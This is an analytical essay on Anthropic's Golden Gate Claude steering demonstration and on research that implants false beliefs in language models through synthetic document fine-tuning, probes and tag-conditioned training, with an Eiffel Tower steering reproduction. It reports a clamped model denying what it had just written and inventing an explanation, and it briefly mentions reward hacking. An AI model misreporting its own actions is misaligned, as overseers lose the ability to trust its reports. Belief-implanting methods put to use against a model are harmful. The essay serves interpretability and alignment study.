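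Of the three features, only the assistant feature relates directly to how the model describes itself. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on dialogues with labelled speakers, such as an interviewer or a secretary. It also activates on the format in which Claude talks to users. With the feature clamped at −2×, the model answered "Who are you?" with "I am a person who is here to help you."

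The clamp suppressed a sign that the text was a dialogue with an assistant, and the model then described itself as a person, though nobody had added that concept. In most of the text that a language model learns from, whoever says "I" is human, so "a person" is a reasonable answer once the signs of an AI assistant are gone. If this is how it works, Claude's answer to "Who are you?" depends partly on what kind of text it takes itself to be in. The feature may instead belong to a more direct representation of the model itself, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

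### A false belief about the text

In normal use, the addition feature indicates that a function adds, and the code error feature indicates that a program contains a mistake. Clamping these features made the model respond as though these things were true. By the same reasoning, clamping the bridge feature should produce the false belief *this text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge*. Nothing in the feature's ordinary activity supports the different claim *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*.

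The first proposition could lead to the second. A reader who is certain that a conversation is about the Golden Gate Bridge and sees the question "what is your physical form?" might well conclude that the question is addressed to the bridge, as in a children's book or a museum display. Claude's training text contains plenty of talking objects. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for inanimate objects that show desires or sentience, and they list it among the features related to the model's representation of itself. They do not report whether that feature was active during the bridge exchange.

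If the model takes every conversation to be about the bridge, that would also explain why it brings up the bridge in recipes, which a simple belief that it is the bridge would not. The bridge feature would then behave much like the code features, so we wouldn't need a special theory for it.

The model can see that a message about pancakes doesn't mention the bridge, but the addition test suggests that this isn't enough to prevent the mistake. In that test, the multiplication sign was visible and the model still described the function as a sum.

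It is harder to distinguish salience from a false belief about the text, because both predict nearly the same conversations. Either would bring the bridge into recipes and into answers about physical form. The predictions differ when someone asks the clamped model about the text itself. For example, someone could give it a message about pancakes, ask whether the message mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and ask it to quote the relevant words. A model that believes the text concerns the bridge should say yes, and might make up a quotation, much as the model with the code error feature made up an error message. If the bridge is merely salient, the model should usually say no, perhaps adding a remark about the bridge. A model whose only false belief is that it is a bridge should also say no, since that belief would not prevent it from reading the message correctly.

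## What users saw when the clamped model was public for 24 hours

Templeton and colleagues' paper came out on Tuesday, 21 May 2024. Later that week, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anyone could talk to it on claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat site, by clicking the Golden Gate logo on the right of the screen. Its replies came with the warning "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model." Users were posting their conversations by Friday, 24 May, and Anthropic took the model down after it had been public for about 24 hours.

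During that day, users could test the clamped model in ways the paper doesn't report. They could ask a follow-up question, point out what the model had just written, or forbid it to mention the bridge. The paper's evidence that the model took itself for a bridge is its answer to one question, so users' longer conversations are useful evidence, even though nobody collected them systematically.

Anthropic said it wanted people to see the impact of interpretability work, research into what happens inside a model. Being able to find and alter features made the company more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It said the same technique can change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. None of this required Anthropic to find out what the model believed, and it did not try to do so in the announcement.

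According to the announcement, nobody had told the model to play a part, either in conversation or through a system prompt, which is extra text that a developer attaches to every input. Every layer of the network processes a system prompt, so a model given one could in principle explain its behaviour by referring to its instructions. The clamp adds no text, so when a user asked Golden Gate Claude why it kept mentioning the bridge, the only relevant evidence in the conversation was what the two of them had already written.

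Anthropic did not say in the announcement how strongly it had clamped the feature, though the paper's 10× is a natural guess. A public reply may therefore differ from the answer in the paper because of the question, chance or the strength of the clamp.

### Anthropic's three examples

Anthropic paraphrased three typical replies and did not publish the transcripts. One reply advised the user to spend $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Salience and a desire explain this advice equally well, and both explain it better than a self-belief does, because the reply treats the bridge as a place to visit rather than as the speaker. This evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic may have changed "me" to "the Golden Gate Bridge" when paraphrasing. A toll is also one of the few small expenses a visitor can have at a bridge, so the reply suited the question and the model was still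 keeping track of what the user had asked.

When asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. A love story needs a lover and a beloved, but the writer can choose who they are, so if the clamp made the bridge salient, we would expect the bridge to take one of the roles. If the model believed that it was the bridge, we might expect the bridge to tell the story, although authors often write about characters other than themselves. The desire for the bridge in the story is the car's, so it is no better evidence of what the model wants than a novel about a jewel thief is of what the novelist wants.

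Anthropic's third example is that if you ask the model what it imagines it looks like, it "will likely" say that it imagines it looks like the bridge. Imagining an appearance doesn't require believing in it, so a model that represents itself as a computer program could give this answer without contradicting itself. The answer fits all three readings. The word "likely" suggests that some replies were different, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

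### The pelican and the pretzels

More informative examples come from the programmer Simon Willison, who posted two of his exchanges on his blog on 24 May. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate" and wrote that the name would suit the pelican "with its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

This phrase most naturally means that the pelican has the cables, though grammatically they could also belong to the bridge. If the pelican has them, the model gave the bridge's properties to something other than itself. We should expect this if the clamp adds the same direction to every token and later layers attach the bridge to whatever they are processing. A false belief about the model's own identity would not explain why a pelican has suspension cables. The example makes "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" look less special, because the model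 may have confused the pelican with the bridge in the same way.

Willison also asked for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply had a title, a list of ingredients and seven numbered steps. The first ingredient was a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks". The list also included a gallon of seawater, along with plausible amounts of flour, sugar, two kinds of chocolate chips and optional peanuts.

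The word "pretzel" appears in the recipe's title and introduction but not in its ingredients or steps. The cook lays a length of the bridge flat, forms bricks from the dough, and flies over the bridge in a hot air balloon or helicopter. Later the cook wipes away any fog and pours warm chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination", which remains open to pedestrians. The final step is to enjoy a chocolate-covered Golden Gate Bridge experience.

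This fits poorly with the simplest version of the salience reading, under which the bridge should appear first where a recipe leaves the most open, such as the occasion for serving it. Here the bridge replaced the food the user had asked for. If the clamp was strong enough to override even a word that the context strongly favored, it is unclear why the flour, the sugar and the measuring cups remained.

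The recipe makes more sense if the later layers processed the request as one for a chocolate-covered bridge. Flour and chocolate would still belong in the answer, and only the thing to be covered would change. That would be a false belief about the text, like the one the clamped addition feature may have produced about a multiplication function. Salience could still explain the recipe if a large object with a definite shape can replace a pretzel much more easily than it can replace sugar. A self-belief explains the recipe less well than either, because the instructions are to pour chocolate over the bridge, with no suggestion that this means pouring it over the speaker.

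A desire to talk about the bridge is compatible with the recipe but explains little about it. Such a desire would lead us to expect plenty of bridge content, but not that the pretzels would disappear. A cheerful paragraph about picnicking by the bay would have supplied plenty of bridge content too.

### Users disagreed about what they were seeing

People who described the model that week interpreted its behavior differently. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected many of their reactions in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, and wrote that the amplified model thinks it is the physical bridge and also gets obsessed. One commentator, Davidad, spoke of making an AI "believe that it's a bridge". Another, Jonathan Mannhart, liked having a model with a personality that would "excitedly talk about a topic it finds fascinating", which is closer to a desire or an interest than to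 a belief about oneself. He wanted a version for learning in which he could choose the topic.

A user called Jskf thought the clamp broke the model too much, because it made the model misread questions as well as change the subject. Jskf wanted a slider to set the clamp's strength. If Jskf is right about the misreading, the clamp interfered with how the model used the input, as well as making the bridge likely to appear in the output.

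The model could misread a question without having a belief about the bridge. A very strong clamp weakens everything else that later layers read from the residual stream, so some of the question may be lost.

*Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, a chat thread among software developers who tried the model while it was available, contains a similar report. One developer offered to pass on a message and was surprised by how much the replies varied between attempts. In the first, the model misunderstood the offer and didn't mention the bridge. In the second, it misunderstood again and quickly turned to the Golden Gate. In the third, it stayed on the subject, a man named Josh, a little longer before turning to the bridge.

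It is unclear whether the clamp caused this misreading too, because the thread doesn't show which model gave the first reply. The same developer had at first overlooked the bridge logo and talked to regular Claude by mistake. If regular Claude gave that reply, the unclamped model had misunderstood the offer in the same way, and the clamp would have caused only the change of subject.

### A game the model kept losing

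The best record of a longer conversation is *golden gate claude, round 1*, which a user posted on 24 May. In it, the model said that its name was Claude and that it had no physical form. When the user then asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it denied having any obsession or fixation.

The user tried again, asking why the model *kept mentioning* the bridge. The model replied "You're absolutely right" and said it did not keep mentioning the bridge, although the user had said the opposite. It also claimed that its first message hadn't mentioned the bridge and had only described views of "the iconic bridge from my perspective". That message had opened by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge.

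In the same reply, the model said that it had decided to be whimsical and pretend that it was in San Francisco. Play-acting would count against all three readings, but the model's explanation deserves little trust, because in that reply it was wrong even about what it had written a few lines earlier, which it could check. It also had no information about the clamp in the text it could read. It had been asked for an explanation, and being whimsical is a plausible one for a chatbot that has been talking oddly.

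The user next proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model agreed and promised not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". When the user asked how it was doing, it described fog, sunshine and marine winds in the bay area without naming the city or the bridge. When the user asked again who it was, it brought up San Francisco's landmarks and wrote that it would try to answer without mentioning "the massive bridge". The user told the model that it had lost, and it replied that it couldn't resist and should have paid more attention to the user's words.

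They played again, and the user asked where the model was located. The model replied that it couldn't say because that would involve discussing "the iconic bridge". It then gave a bright orange colour and churning fog as "hints" that it was nowhere near San Francisco.

The model's switch to hints after a user forbade the name looks much more like salience than desire. Hints could be a sign of desire if they were a way around the ban, but the model had already mentioned the bridge two sentences earlier. The hints were also supposed to show that the model was *not* near the bridge, and they showed the opposite. The concept seems to appear wherever a sentence leaves room for it, including sentences about avoiding it.

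After one more failed round, the model replied with a laugh that it supposed it should "embrace" the bridge and that it would never get tired of admiring her beauty. A reader might conclude from this reply alone that the model loved the bridge, or from the earlier replies alone that it was trying hard to avoid it. The clamp was presumably the same throughout, so the change in tone must have come from the course of the conversation or from chance.

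The transcript fits least well with the self-belief reading, on which the model believed it was the bridge. The model never said that it was the bridge. The user asked "who are you?" twice, several replies apart, and both times the model said that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, without a physical form. By Chalmers's standard that a belief should show up as a stable answer, this is slight evidence that the model believed it was Claude. The model's account of its location was much less stable. It said it was at the bridge welcoming visitors, then in the cloud as computer code, and finally on the Pacific coast with the bridge in view to the west.

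### "Whoops, let me start over"

In another exchange, the model interrupted itself without prompting from the user. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that someone asked for an apple pie recipe that specifically excluded the bridge. The model gave a few steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It started a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over", said it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie while leaving out the bridge, and added, "They don't actually go together."

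It is natural to imagine a struggle here, in which the model held the bridge back for several steps and then weakened. But a constant, fairly small chance of slipping would produce the same pattern. Suppose that the user's instruction cuts the chance of mentioning the bridge to 5% at each point where a mention is possible, and that the points are independent (a simplification, with invented numbers). The chance of getting through $n$ such points without a mention is

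$$P(\text{no mention}) = 0.95^n$$

The chance of avoiding the bridge is 77% over the first five points, so the recipe will usually start well, but only 13% over forty. The bridge can therefore appear eventually even if the chance of mentioning it is the same at every point. Once it appears, it becomes part of the text that all the layers process, and the model can then detect that it contradicts the user's request.

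The "Whoops" still shows that the model could compare what it had written with what the user had asked for and treat the difference as a mistake. This counts against the idea that a goal of talking about the bridge had replaced Claude's usual goal of doing what users ask. It also counts somewhat against the idea that the model believed the whole conversation was about the bridge, since a model with that belief would have less reason to start again. Neither point is strong, because both rest on one exchange.

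Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey noticed this behaviour and wondered whether a model could also detect its cause, which led to the company's later experiments with concept injection. Anthropic's post about those experiments, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), says that Golden Gate Claude showed no sign of noticing its obsession until its own replies had repeatedly brought up the bridge.

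This is plausible because the clamp affects the lower layers only through the words the model has already written. On this account, the model's information about its obsession came from the text of the conversation, much as the user's did.

The two transcripts fit Anthropic's remark only loosely. In the game, the model had mentioned the bridge in three replies when the user asked why it kept bringing it up, yet it denied doing so. It admitted to a problem only after the user had set a rule and told the model it had broken it. In the apple pie conversation, it admitted a mistake after a single mention. The difference may be that in both cases where the model admitted a mistake, there was an explicit rule to compare its words with. In its post, Anthropic also uses the remark to contrast the model with newer ones, and doesn't say how many conversations the remark is based on. Transformer similarly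 gives only a general impression, that the model mostly seemed unaware of its own strangeness, with occasional exceptions.

### Was the model fighting the clamp?

Nearly two years after the release, people were still arguing about what Golden Gate Claude had been trying to do. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), a forum post about the limits of steering, compares weak steering of a human to an intrusive thought and strong steering to obsessive-compulsive disorder or a delusion. According to the post, Golden Gate Claude constantly brought up the bridge inappropriately, but it did not strategically steer conversations towards the bridge to produce as much text about it as possible.

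In the comments, Fiora Starlight proposed drugs as another analogy, since someone who has taken acid can recognize its effects and try to resist them. Starlight recalled that the model often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded, while "fighting an effect that was difficult to overcome". But Starlight also recalled that users could get it into states where it was "thrilled" to be thinking about the bridge and wanted nothing more than to swoon over it.

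The author replied that drugs don't insert specific content, and that no drug makes a person talk about rabbits in every conversation. The author also thought that whether a model "wants" to resist may not matter, because it might correct for steering without being aware of it. Another commenter saw almost no reason to compare steering with mental illness and attributed resistance to self-repair, a tendency of networks to compensate when something disturbs part of their processing.

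Starlight's observations don't contradict the post's claim, since a model could both fail to pursue the bridge strategically and try to avoid it. If "fighting" describes what happened, it is evidence against a desire for the bridge, because a system that wants something doesn't usually struggle to get away from it. The thrilled states seem to be evidence for a desire, though a model could be thrilled and still have no plan to keep the subject going.

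The game transcript contains something like both states, which supports Starlight's description of the behaviour but not any particular explanation of it. Claude's training to follow instructions pulls the output away from a forbidden topic and the clamp pulls it back, so the result will read like a struggle whether or not any part of the model represents the clamp as something to resist. Once a conversation has turned into a celebration of the bridge, a language model will also tend to continue it. Starlight was writing from memory and gave no transcripts in the comment, so it is hard to know how common either state was.

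### Reach, and what the screenshots leave out

The clearest result of the 24 hours is that raising one feature at a middle layer affected a wide range of responses, including recipes, pet names, stories, spending advice and the model's account of itself. Transformer also reports effects on science and relationship advice. A false belief about only the model's identity could not explain most of these effects.

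The replies also stayed fluent. The pretzel recipe was grammatical and correctly formatted, and the model in the game answered in complete, mostly relevant sentences. The model was less successful at being useful or accurate, including in the recipe.

Anthropic also got a technical method across to the public. On 31 May, its researcher Josh Batson explained the experiment on the technology podcast Hard Fork, whose listing for the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), called it a major breakthrough. Some researchers thought the reaction was out of proportion. Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that much of the hype came from people who had never come across steering. It was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer, but he considered this a difference "in degree not kind". Stephen Casper had predicted on 5 May, with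 95% confidence, that the paper would pick some features that looked interpretable and test them by turning them up or down. He complained of "cherry-picked examples", though one of the paper's authors denied this to Mowshowitz.

Users chose which replies from the public demonstration to post. People share replies that are funny or strange, so a sensible answer about tax returns was unlikely to be shared. If users held 100,000 conversations and the model called itself the bridge in 1% of them (both numbers are invented), there could still be 1,000 screenshots of it doing so. The screenshots in circulation would look much the same if the rate were 60%.

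Users' transcripts also lack a comparison with the unclamped model on the same prompts. This matters most for the transcripts that seem to reveal an inner life. Regular Claude also apologizes when a user says it has lost a game, and it may well repeat a forbidden word while agreeing not to use it. It also talks about the bridge if the prompt suggests it. After the logo had disappeared, someone in the developers' thread asked about Golden Gate Claude. In a reply evidently from regular Claude, the model said it had no information about a place of that name and briefly explained the Golden Gate strait and bridge. The user in the game kept typing "san francisco" and "golden gate bridge", so some of the mentions that made the model lose might have appeared without any clamp.

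It would have helped to compare the clamped model with regular Claude under a system prompt telling it to bring up the bridge at every opportunity, to see whether their excuses and moments of delight differed. It would also have helped to clamp an unrelated feature equally hard. If that model misread questions and denied what it had just written too, those failures would come from the size of the disturbance rather than from the bridge feature in particular.

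Users could not run either comparison, because Anthropic controlled the clamp. While the model was online, they could still have asked it the same question about its identity in fifty fresh conversations and counted the answers. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, so an outsider who wants to do this now has to clamp a different model.

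## How a false belief implanted by training is tested

Templeton and colleagues amplified a concept inside a model, and the model produced a sentence that sounds like a belief. Other researchers choose a false claim, try to train a model to believe it, and then test whether they succeeded. They need to distinguish a belief from a sentence the model has merely learned to repeat, and Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge raises the same problem.

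In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers wanted to measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

### From one false fact to 40,000 documents

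Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on documents another model wrote. They adapted it from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), by Rowan Wang and colleagues.

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true. For the false claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, the description gives a result of 52% to 48%, explains the turnout in rural counties and describes the legal aftermath.
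2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of particular documents of each kind, and then write them.
3. Have a model criticize and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag in front of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train the target model to predict the text of all these documents, but not the tag.

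For each fact, the researchers used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less where it was only indirectly relevant. A model can therefore give the implanted answer to a direct question without having absorbed much of what follows from it. Golden Gate Claude's answer to "What is your physical form?" has the same limitation as evidence, because that is also a direct question.

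The researchers compared this training with two methods that require fewer resources, prompting and direct editing. They had Claude write 20 system prompts that argued for the false fact and kept the most effective one. They did the direct editing with AlphaEdit, an algorithm that changes the weights linking a subject to an attribute, such as cakes to a baking temperature of 350°F.

### Distant questions and direct challenges

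The researchers tested whether a model uses an implanted fact by asking it about things that depend on that fact. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner. They had another model judge whether each reply fitted the false world or the real one, and left out ambiguous replies.

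Document training and prompting both did well here, except on the most absurd facts. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Direct editing did poorly because it often changed one consequence of a fact without making the others consistent with it.

The prompted model's success calls for caution, because a model that is only following instructions will also use the false fact in its work. Challenging the models better distinguishes belief from following instructions. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. When asked about Kansas, the prompted model now said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

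They also asked models to find the error in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. The trained models kept most of their false facts in both tests. Prompted models often gave them up, and edited models did badly throughout.

Pretending is harder to rule out, since a model that is pretending can keep giving false answers under questioning. The researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It stuck to moderately plausible falsehoods much less often than the trained model did. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend. The model stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions.

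Giving the model more time to reason made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, at most 10% of the reasoning traces switched between the false fact and the true one. Slocum and colleagues note that this may only be because developers have not trained such models to question their beliefs.

The trained models did often abandon the false fact when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a false account from the same simulated search also persuaded the untrained model, which had known the truth. So the result probably reflects how much models defer to search results, and isn't good evidence that the trained models still knew the truth.

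### What probes found, and which facts failed

Behaviour can mislead, so Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's activations. They trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then gave the probe pairs of statements, one with the implanted claim and one with the real fact, and counted a success only if it both classed the implanted claim as true and classed the real fact as false.

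Facts taught through documents and facts given in prompts both passed this test, except for the most absurd ones. But the model had abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so passing this test is not enough to show that a belief is deep.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained the model on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. If the probe still classified an implanted falsehood as true, nothing it had learned from the other subjects distinguished that falsehood from a truth. The researchers included implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting traces of synthetic text.

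| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge, after document training | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Detected none |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
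| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

The success in the top row is less impressive because the untrained model already found many of those events plausible. Detection by the probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The researchers broke down a probe of this kind with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for false statements, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have learned to detect surprise.

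The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether it believed the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post that replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that we can easily check. On that view, it is more useful to report which tendencies a model has, and there may be no single answer to whether it believes a claim.

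### Salience without the belief, and belief without the salience

In a simple version of document training, without the tag and the web pages, models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong, as Golden Gate Claude did with the bridge. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when someone asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy.

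Slocum and colleagues treated this as a matter of salience. The researchers told models they had recently been trained on some false information and asked what it was, and also asked the same question about *true* information. The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases, so it seems to have come up because it was prominent, whether or not the model believed the implanted information.

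Adding the tag and the web pages greatly reduced these stray mentions but left the belief largely intact. A model can therefore have a false belief about a subject and rarely bring it up.

The researchers also ran 2,000 web texts unrelated to the implanted fact through a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, before and after training, and compared its activations. The average difference still carried information about the fact. When they added more of this difference to the trained model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the synthetic documents.

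A shift that appears on unrelated text resembles weak steering. Mixing more ordinary text into the training reduced the shift, but the model kept answering in line with the false fact. This suggests that the part of the training most like a clamp caused the salience, and that the belief depended on something else. The evidence comes from one small model, but it counts against treating frequent mentions of the bridge as a sign of belief.

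### Testing "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

The claim "I am a bridge" would probably be hard to implant, like the inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact was easier to implant if the model already gave the false answer a higher probability before it was trained on that fact. They did not test claims about what the model itself is, but Claude's training strongly supports the answer that it is an AI.

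A tester could begin with questions whose answers depend on what the speaker is. Some of these questions have partial answers in Anthropic's examples, the two exchanges Willison posted, and the published transcript of the game in which the model tried not to mention the bridge.

| Question | Answer that a self-belief predicts | What these sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| What is your physical form? | A steel bridge | The bridge, in the reply that Anthropic quotes; none, according to the model in the game |
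| Who are you, and who made you? | The bridge; its engineers and builders | Claude, made by Anthropic, both times the user asked who it was |
| Where are you? | Across the strait at San Francisco | At the bridge, in the cloud as code, and on the coast looking at the bridge |
| What do you weigh? | The weight of a large bridge | No answer |
| Can you write code? | No, or surprise at the question | No direct answer, though the model wrote a recipe and a love story |

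Other users may have asked about weight or code in conversations that never became well known. The answers about location seem to count against the idea that the model believed it was the bridge. However, the user had forbidden any mention of the bridge before the last one, which gave the model a reason to avoid the obvious reply.

The question about code may not settle whether the model believes it is a bridge, because a model that believed it was a talking bridge, like one in a children's story, might see no reason why it couldn't program. A better test would follow the smart oven example and set a task where the answer depends on the belief. The tester could ask the model to estimate its own yearly running costs. A model that believed it was a bridge should list paint, steel and toll staff, while one that believed it was a language model should list chips and electricity. The tester could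 also ask it to fill in a form with fields for owner, date of completion and main material, without mentioning bridges.

Even here, the model might include paint in the budget only because the bridge is salient. As a control, it could fill in the same form for the user or for a bakery. If it also describes the bakery as made of orange steel, its answers would be weak evidence of how it represents itself. This is a real possibility, since Willison's pelican had suspension cables.

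If the model passed, it should then face the challenges. The tester could tell it that someone had altered its activations and ask what it actually believes it is, or present "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" as another model's statement and ask what is wrong with it. Slocum and colleagues found that models were somewhat better at catching an implanted falsehood when they thought another model had written it. *Shallow Beliefs (2026)* includes a similar check, in which researchers ask a model to judge its own outputs, both as its own and in the third person. (That study concerns reward hacking, where a model gets a high training score by cheating. As its title reports, document training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow.)

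Probing a clamped model requires some care. Suppose that a probe scores a statement as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ and classes it as true if the score is above zero. At the clamped layer, the score becomes

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}' + b = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b + (c-s_k)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_k$$

The last term is nearly the same for every statement, because $c$ is much larger than the feature's natural strength $s_k$. For example, if "I am a language model" scores 2, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" scores −2, and the clamp adds about 3 to both, they then score about 5 and 1, so the probe classes both as true. It would probably also class "I am the Eiffel Tower" as true.

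It matters that Slocum and colleagues required the probe to reverse *both* verdicts, because a uniform shift can't do that. The layers before the clamp process each statement exactly as they would without it, so a probe at the clamped layer would detect only the shift. To learn whether the network has drawn any conclusion from the bridge signal, the tester would have to probe a later layer.

### A belief that ends when the clamp does

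A defender of the self-belief reading might call this comparison unfair. Document training changes the weights, so it can leave a lasting belief, whereas a clamp's effect ends when the experimenter removes it. The defender could argue that the model might still believe it was a bridge while the clamp was on.

Clamping could, in principle, produce a belief, but at most a passing one. Someone who walks into a dark bedroom and mistakes a coat on a chair for a burglar judges, for a second, that there is a man in the room. They freeze and reach for the light. The judgment disappears when the light comes on, but it was still a judgment. In Chalmers's terms, it was an occurrent belief and not a stored, dispositional one.

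One experiment supports the idea that a temporary state can have some depth. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each fact in a tag in the prompt before the documents about it. They then put new false facts in the tag. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source.

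On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The researchers chose a learning rate at which the model did not believe the facts without the tag, so the state appeared only when the tag was present. With the tag, the model used most kinds of false fact in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that one fact.

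Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's middle layers into words and measured how strongly terms like "false" and "wrong" appeared. The original model showed many such signs when it read a false fact in the tag, but the trained model did not. The trained model's beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary document training when a user argued back, and egregious false facts remained difficult to implant. A further round of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised some of the scores, but the researchers warn that this may have stopped the model from mentioning its source without deepening its beliefs.

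The objection is right that we shouldn't dismiss a belief just because it depends on the clamp. But the tag held a complete statement, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada, and training had taught the model to treat the tag's contents as knowledge. The clamp supplied only the concept of a bridge, and Claude had no comparable training to treat an amplified feature as information about itself. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that even their own model believes the facts it was given about its own situation, because for those facts they measured only behaviour, which can't distinguish believing a fact from going along with it.

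The distinction also changes what we should expect from a clamped model. A stored belief would be available for every question about what the model is. Under a clamp, the network would have to form the judgment anew each time, and it might do so when asked about its physical form but not when asked its name. The published replies are compatible with that. On this reading, the model judges that it is a bridge only in response to some questions, and has no lasting belief that it is one.

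## How strength changes the effect in an Eiffel Tower copy of the demonstration

Anthropic's paper reports Claude's claim to be the bridge at only one clamp strength, ten times the feature's natural maximum. A clamped model might take itself for a bridge at one strength and only mention bridges at another. Testing this means raising the strength in steps and giving the model the same requests at each one.

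In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) copied Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude demonstration with an open model. Louapre works at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and knew of no earlier public reproduction. He chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris.

### The feature and the scores

Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ready-made sparse autoencoders from Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features of open models and steer with them. At layer 15 of 32, he found only one feature that clearly responded to the Eiffel Tower. It is most active in travel writing, on "el", the last of the three tokens into which Llama's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" ("E", "iff" and "el"). Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

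Louapre first tried the feature on Neuronpedia with two prompts. The right strength for one was wrong for the other:

| Strength | "Who are you?" | "Give me some ideas for starting a business" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model called Llama | An online shop, online courses, pet sitting |
| 8 | A large metal structure | No clear mention of the tower, perhaps a hint of French food and culture |
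| 11 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the tower |

Above 20, nearly everything was gibberish. To choose a strength systematically, Louapre borrowed a scoring method from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of steering. Another language model reads each reply and gives it three grades of 0, 1 or 2: $m$ for mentioning the concept, $i$ for following the instruction and $f$ for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

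$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

$H$ counts as zero whenever any grade is zero. An excellent answer that ignores the tower scores zero, and so does a page that only repeats the tower's name. The prompts came from Alpaca Eval, a collection of about 800 everyday instructions. Louapre used half for tuning and the other half for the final evaluation.

### From no effect to "E E E E E"

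Louapre added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 14 and scored the replies to 50 prompts at each strength. Below 5, the model behaved almost as usual. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, while its fluency and its grades for following instructions fell rather abruptly. Above 10, mentions of the tower became rarer because the text broke down, often into "E E E E E".

"E" is the first piece of "Eiffel". The model seems to have kept starting the name without getting to "iff" and "el", though Louapre doesn't offer this explanation. If this is right, the tower was so prominent at every token that the model had trouble spelling the name.

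The best strength was 8.5, a little under twice the feature's natural maximum and roughly half the length of a typical stream vector at that layer. The usable range around it was narrow. Even at a fixed strength, some prompts gave good results while others failed completely.

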